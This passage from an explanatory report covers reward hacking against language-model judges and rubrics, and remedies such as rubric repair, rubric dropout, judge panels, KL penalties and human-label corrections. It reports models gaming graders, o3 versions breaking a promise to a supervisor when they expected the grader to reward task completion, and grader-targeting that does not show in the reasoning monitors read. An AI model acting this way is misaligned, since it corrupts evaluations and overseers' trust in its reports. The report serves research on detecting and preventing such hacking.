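A general test can miss this kind of damage. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

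### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Ordinary training has no clean reward to compare with, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean reward or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones to predict which feature the policy is exploiting, then narrows down the step at which that feature became common.

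Over the six runs with hacking, the agent's best version estimated the step at which hacking began with an average error of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors, which checked the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points, found no hacking in three of the six runs. The specialised agent cost about five cents a run.

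The test was easier than real monitoring. The agent searched complete logs after training ended, so the results don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during a run. The comparison also left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that changed the style of a widely used product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4 the habit became more obvious, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

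OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with those words. The company doesn't say whether this reward came from a prompted judge, a trained reward model or something else, so the case is evidence about rewards in general and not about language-model judges in particular.

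The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It explains the spread as a feedback loop in which a model learns the habit from the reward, and its outputs then become training examples that strengthen the habit. The parallel rise could have had another cause, but GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

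OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

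OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy or usefulness, and it calls a single mention of a goblin harmless or even charming. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an unintended preference reached users than that quality fell. Such a preference can easily escape notice, since the habit never showed up as a sudden drop in a test score. Complaints from users and staff led to the investigation.

### Models that side with their grader

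Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can come to exploit a judge even if it has no concept of one. But a model might also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. Reward hacking can happen without reward-seeking, as when a model learns one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult software tests, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well for as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

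Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
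2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They had both copies write code, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the two copies use the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Reversing the preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader prefers might infer that users prefer it too.

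The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that didn't include safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and mixed on some longer ones.

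They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke promises at about the same rate before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

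The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), checks the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in the version that cheated. The gaps for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points. The method also usually identified which party a model had learned to please, but it failed on three of four tests for a model trained to please users.

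The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. This evidence doesn't show that a policy trained on essay scores would try to please its judge. A policy that did might find biases it would not find by chance. In CHERRL, the policy did not exploit two biases, probably because it rarely wrote the features they rewarded. A model that reasons about its judge could try such features on purpose.

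Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%.

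## Ways to make the score harder to exploit

A stronger judge reduces reward hacking, and a good signal for when to stop training limits how much of it occurs, but neither fixes a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Developers can also change the rubric, vary which parts of it count, add judges or restrict how far training moves the policy. These remedies target different errors, and most of the evidence for them comes from other language models' scores.

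### How generated rubrics fail

Training can require thousands of rubrics, so developers often have a language model write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task asked for a single probability, with no hedging, that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer that exploited this scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the probability couldn't be determined from the evidence scored 36.

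The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, with no hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the first answer against a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit.

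A rubric fails if an answer that violates the list of permitted claims scores at least as high as the honest answer. On the main set of 150 tasks, failure rates for eleven rubric-writing models ranged from 8% (Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 harder tasks, they ranged from 36% to 98%, partly because the researchers had picked tasks on which at least two of three models had failed. Rubrics based on the list never failed on those 45 tasks, but they used information that the rubric-writing models didn't have.

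Telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. Failures on the harder tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. The drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

The test is harsher than ordinary training, where a policy usually isn't shown the rubric and has to find its flaws by trial and error, although it gets many thousands of tries.

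### Rubrics that separate the best drafts

As a policy improves, more of its drafts meet the obvious criteria, so the reward depends on differences among good drafts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward errors matter most among these high-scoring drafts. In its method, a language model writes each rubric from examples of strong answers, so that the criteria separate good answers from better ones. For the headache question, "says when to see a doctor" might become "names the warning signs that need urgent care".

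Developers of a competing method, described next, later found that this helps. Rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* picked the better of two answers 74.0% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. But they did slightly worse on a set of difficult chat questions, at 72.4% against 74.7%. Comparing strong answers also can't reveal a fault that none of them contains.

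### Repairing a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for such faults by having a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but fails the user. For example, if the headache rubric's only criterion is that an answer says when to see a doctor, the model could write, "See a doctor if the headaches last more than ten years."

If this answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the criterion, perhaps so that the answer must tell the user to see a doctor if the headaches get worse or wake them at night. The software keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

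| How the rubric was written | Accuracy on pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |
| RubricArmor, describing possible faults without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, writing answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |

The last two rows suggest that the gain depends on having a concrete bad answer to test. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, because the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of test sets. The repaired rubrics also did better than the direct ones when five other judges used them.

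The benefit in training was smaller. The researchers trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 user requests. Qwen2.5 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on direct rubrics, 31.9% with *Chasing the Tail* and 33.6% with RubricArmor. For the newer Qwen3 4B, RubricArmor beat direct rubrics by only 0.7 points. GPT-4.1 judged these results and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training scores, so the two may favor similar answers. The study also didn't compare a training score with a more trusted one over time, so it provides only indirect evidence that repaired rubrics reduce reward hacking.

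Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but a developer runs them only once, before training. The main weakness is that the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it has not learned that a piece of medical advice is dangerous, it will miss the danger in all four roles.

### Criteria that penalise faults

Rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include encourage long answers with more errors, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run. One response is to add criteria that subtract points for false claims, padding or self-praise. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RIFL, that adds a fixed set of such criteria to every rubric, and points out that someone has to write them.

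The closest test used general requirements, not penalties. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added the same general requirements to every human-written rubric and trained Qwen2.5 7B with the expanded rubrics. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. The requirements may have discouraged padding, although the differences are small.

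A fixed list of faults covers only those its author expected, and the judge still has to detect them. In Alexander's study of data science projects, only one of seven planted faults substantially lowered the grader's scores, so a penalty for the other six would have had little effect with that grader.

### Updating the rubric during training

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria to the rubric as the policy changes. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A separate model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that update.

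| Rubric in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from pairs, earlier version = starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With criteria from pairs, earlier version = previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than examining them one at a time. The largest gain, 8.6 points, shrinks to 2.4 after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

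Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the judge checks every criterion correctly and that each added criterion belongs in the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* shows that the second assumption can fail, because a model can write a criterion that rewards a false claim.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, goes further and trains the rubric writer too. This model sees all the drafts for a prompt before it writes the criteria. Part of its reward for each criterion is:

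separation = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of drafts that meet the criterion. The reward is highest, at 0.25, when half the drafts meet it, and zero when all or none do. On its own, this reward would favor an irrelevant criterion, such as whether an answer has an even number of sentences, as much as a useful one. The researchers therefore also apply the new criteria to older answers with a known ranking and reward the rubric writer when the criteria rank those answers correctly.

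Removing the separation reward lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy from 58.1% to 52.7%. Removing the ranked answers lowered it only to 56.9%, so the rubric writer could probably already identify fairly well which differences mattered.

Training Qwen3 8B with these rubrics raised its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, from 57.8 to 64.3. Training it instead with fixed rubrics from a model almost thirty times larger than the rubric writer raised the score only to 61.6. A second round of training also went better with an updated rubric writer than with the old one.

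WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer search questions. In a live comparison with the previous model, users searched more and stayed longer, though the company gives no figures. The comparison measured engagement, not the accuracy of the answers.

The extra model calls slow down training. When drafts are equally good, a rubric writer that looks for differences between them may reward trivial ones, and GRPO turns even small score differences into full-sized updates.

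### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric gives a policy a stable target. If starting every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies the criterion "well-organised", every update can reinforce the habit, whatever the summary contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues proposed a simple countermeasure in August 2026:

1. At each training step, the software removes a random share of the criteria from each prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three.
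2. All the drafts for that prompt get their reward from the same remaining criteria.
3. The next time the prompt comes up, the software makes a new random selection.

The drafts have to be scored on the same selection of criteria, or their scores aren't comparable. For example, if the software kept two criteria separately for each draft from the first section's four-item headache rubric, it might score draft A on seeing a doctor and caffeine, and draft B on safe advice and caffeine. A would get 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77, while B would get 1.0 / 1.0 and win, although B is the worse answer.

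Dropout makes a lead on a single criterion a less reliable source of reward. Suppose one draft leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both drafts lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first draft's lead and 1 point for the second's. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an unproven intuition, that this extra noise may slow the policy's progress towards shortcuts that satisfy one criterion. The average reward for a shortcut stays in the same proportion to other rewards, so there is little reason to expect dropout to eliminate the shortcut.

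The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policy's answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after hacking had begun.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
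| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. By step 600, the 8B science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were often close, such as 31.2 and 31.5 for the 8B medical policy. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain much less from dropout than the table suggests.

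The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. With the second run, the table's largest medical gain disappears. The 8B science policy's gains of six to seven points are more convincing, but they also come from single runs.

Yang, Guo and colleagues recommend dropping 30–50% of the criteria. When they tested different rates on the 8B medical policy, it gained 0.6 points at 20%, 1.0 at 30%, 0.4 at 40% and 2.0 at 50%, and lost 0.5 at 60%. Differences this small could be variation between runs. But a loss at high rates is plausible, because the remaining criteria may no longer cover everything that matters.

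Dropout adds almost no computation, since the judge checks the full rubric in one call anyway. But it can't supply a missing criterion, and it does little to correct a judge that is too generous on every criterion. After the 8B medical policy was trained with half the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini passed it and Sonnet failed it on 37.2% of all test criteria, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

### Dropping similar criteria together

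Rubrics often contain redundant criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted a few criteria from the rubrics used to train a reward model, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. Redundancy weakens dropout because a remaining criterion can reward the same shortcut as the one removed. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time.

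Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria before training and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement they share disappears entirely 50% of the time. At the same dropout rate, it beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. The 2.8-point gain again depends on the choice of run, because it compares the second run of each method. In the first runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

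POW3R, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the drafts, did worse than ordinary training on the 8B medical test, scoring 27.0 compared with 28.2. This seems to conflict with the results for DynamicRubric, which also favours criteria that separate the drafts. The difference may be because DynamicRubric writes new criteria and checks them against ranked answers, while POW3R concentrates the reward on existing criteria that the policy may already be exploiting.

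### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from different model families can reduce the effect of errors specific to one model. If only one of three judges overrates ornate writing, averaging their scores cuts the undeserved bonus to a third, and a majority vote may remove it. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of a related remedy, combining several trained reward models. Coste and colleagues found that this helps against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

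Panels are weaker when judges make the same mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check the policy, so their study doesn't show whether training on the panel's scores would have prevented the hacking.

The way a panel combines its verdicts can matter as much as which models are on it. Qin and colleagues used the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores throughout, and changed only the model that checked for forbidden claims. Opus 5 found successful attacks in 15 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. The other two models also flagged all 15 of Opus 5's cases. A panel that required a unanimous verdict would therefore report 15 attacks, while one that needed only one model to flag a case would report at least 34. Nobody has established which count is more accurate.

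A panel also multiplies the compute needed to score every draft, so it may be more practical to train on one judge and use the others as a check.

### A judge kept out of training

A held-out judge provides a reference reward that can reveal hacking but doesn't prevent it. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the held-out judge, Sonnet, cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but it was affordable because it scored only occasional samples.

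The trend in a held-out judge's scores is more informative than their level. A judge that is always five points too harsh won't show a fall in scores for that reason while the training score rises. But a bias that depends on style can cause such a fall. If the judge scores long answers too low, its scores may drop when the policy starts giving more thorough ones. If the training and held-out judges share a bias, both scores can rise while quality falls.

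A held-out judge also loses some of its independence when a developer uses it to make decisions. A 600-step run with a check every 20 steps gives 30 versions of the policy, and picking the one with the highest held-out score is a form of best-of-30 selection. That score will be somewhat too high, so the final estimate should use new prompts and preferably human raters. Goel and colleagues did something similar by having experts check the version of their research-plan model that a stronger judge had helped choose.

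### Limits on how far the policy may move

A judge may work well on the starting model's drafts and badly on the unusual ones that appear later in training. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training objective = average score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which reduces exploitation but also limits real improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't raise the best quality reached.

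Some shortcuts require very little movement away from the starting model. Suppose one in a hundred of that model's answers ends with a friendly closing that the judge overrates. A policy that always adds the closing, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of log(100), or about 4.6. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a bonus of 0.01 from the judge outweighs it. Learning to give more careful medical advice could require much more movement, because it changes many words in many answers.

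GRPO usually applies the penalty alongside its standardised scores, so the trade-off is less direct, but it still penalises good changes as well as bad ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 when training on repaired rubrics. They didn't vary it, so their results don't show whether the penalty helped.

### Correcting an average with human labels

If a judge remains biased, a small set of human labels can still correct an estimate based on many judge scores. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, published such a method in April 2026. It estimates how often a model fails, such as how often it gives unsafe advice, using two error rates:

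- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake.

Suppose doctors check a random sample of 200 headache answers and find 30 unsafe and 170 safe. The judge flags 24 of the 30 unsafe answers, so its TPR is 0.80, and 17 of the 170 safe ones, so its FPR is 0.10. It also flags 1,900 of another 10,000 answers, or 19%. The simple correction described in the first section can be written as:

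unsafe rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 12.9%

This calculation treats the two error rates as exact, although they were estimated from only 200 answers, and it leaves out the doctors' direct estimate of the unsafe rate, which is 15%. A maximum-likelihood estimate uses all the data by finding the unsafe rate, TPR and FPR that make both sets of results most probable. Here, it gives an unsafe rate of 14.2%.

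Shen and colleagues use the human labels to calculate a range for each of the two error rates, and keep each estimate within its range. In this example, the ranges are about 0.70–0.86 for the TPR and 0.08–0.13 for the FPR. The fitted values, 0.78 and 0.09, are inside them, so the answer stays at 14.2%. The limits matter when an estimate would otherwise be implausible, which is more likely with few labels.

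In the researchers' tests, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for the judge's more confident and less confident answers reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But limits that are wrong and too narrow add a bias that more judge scores can't remove. An error in the FPR does the most harm when failures are rare, because most answers are then safe.

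The method works only for yes-or-no labels, so a developer with scores from 1 to 10 would first have to choose a threshold, such as counting anything below 5 as a failure. The developer also has to measure the judge's error rates on the policy's current answers. Suppose further training raises the true unsafe rate to 20% but also teaches the policy to disguise unsafe answers, so that the judge's TPR falls to 0.40. The judge then flags 16% of answers (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10). With the old error rates, the simple formula gives an unsafe rate of 8.6%, so the policy seems to have improved.

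Even with up-to-date labels, this method corrects only averages, so it doesn't help a developer choose between two drafts. Among the 200 answers the doctors labeled, 24 of the 41 that the judge flagged were unsafe, but the correction doesn't identify which of the 10,000 other answers the judge got wrong. If the judge passes both headache draft A and the falsely reassuring draft B, the correction gives the developer a better estimate of how often such mistakes happen but no reason to choose A.
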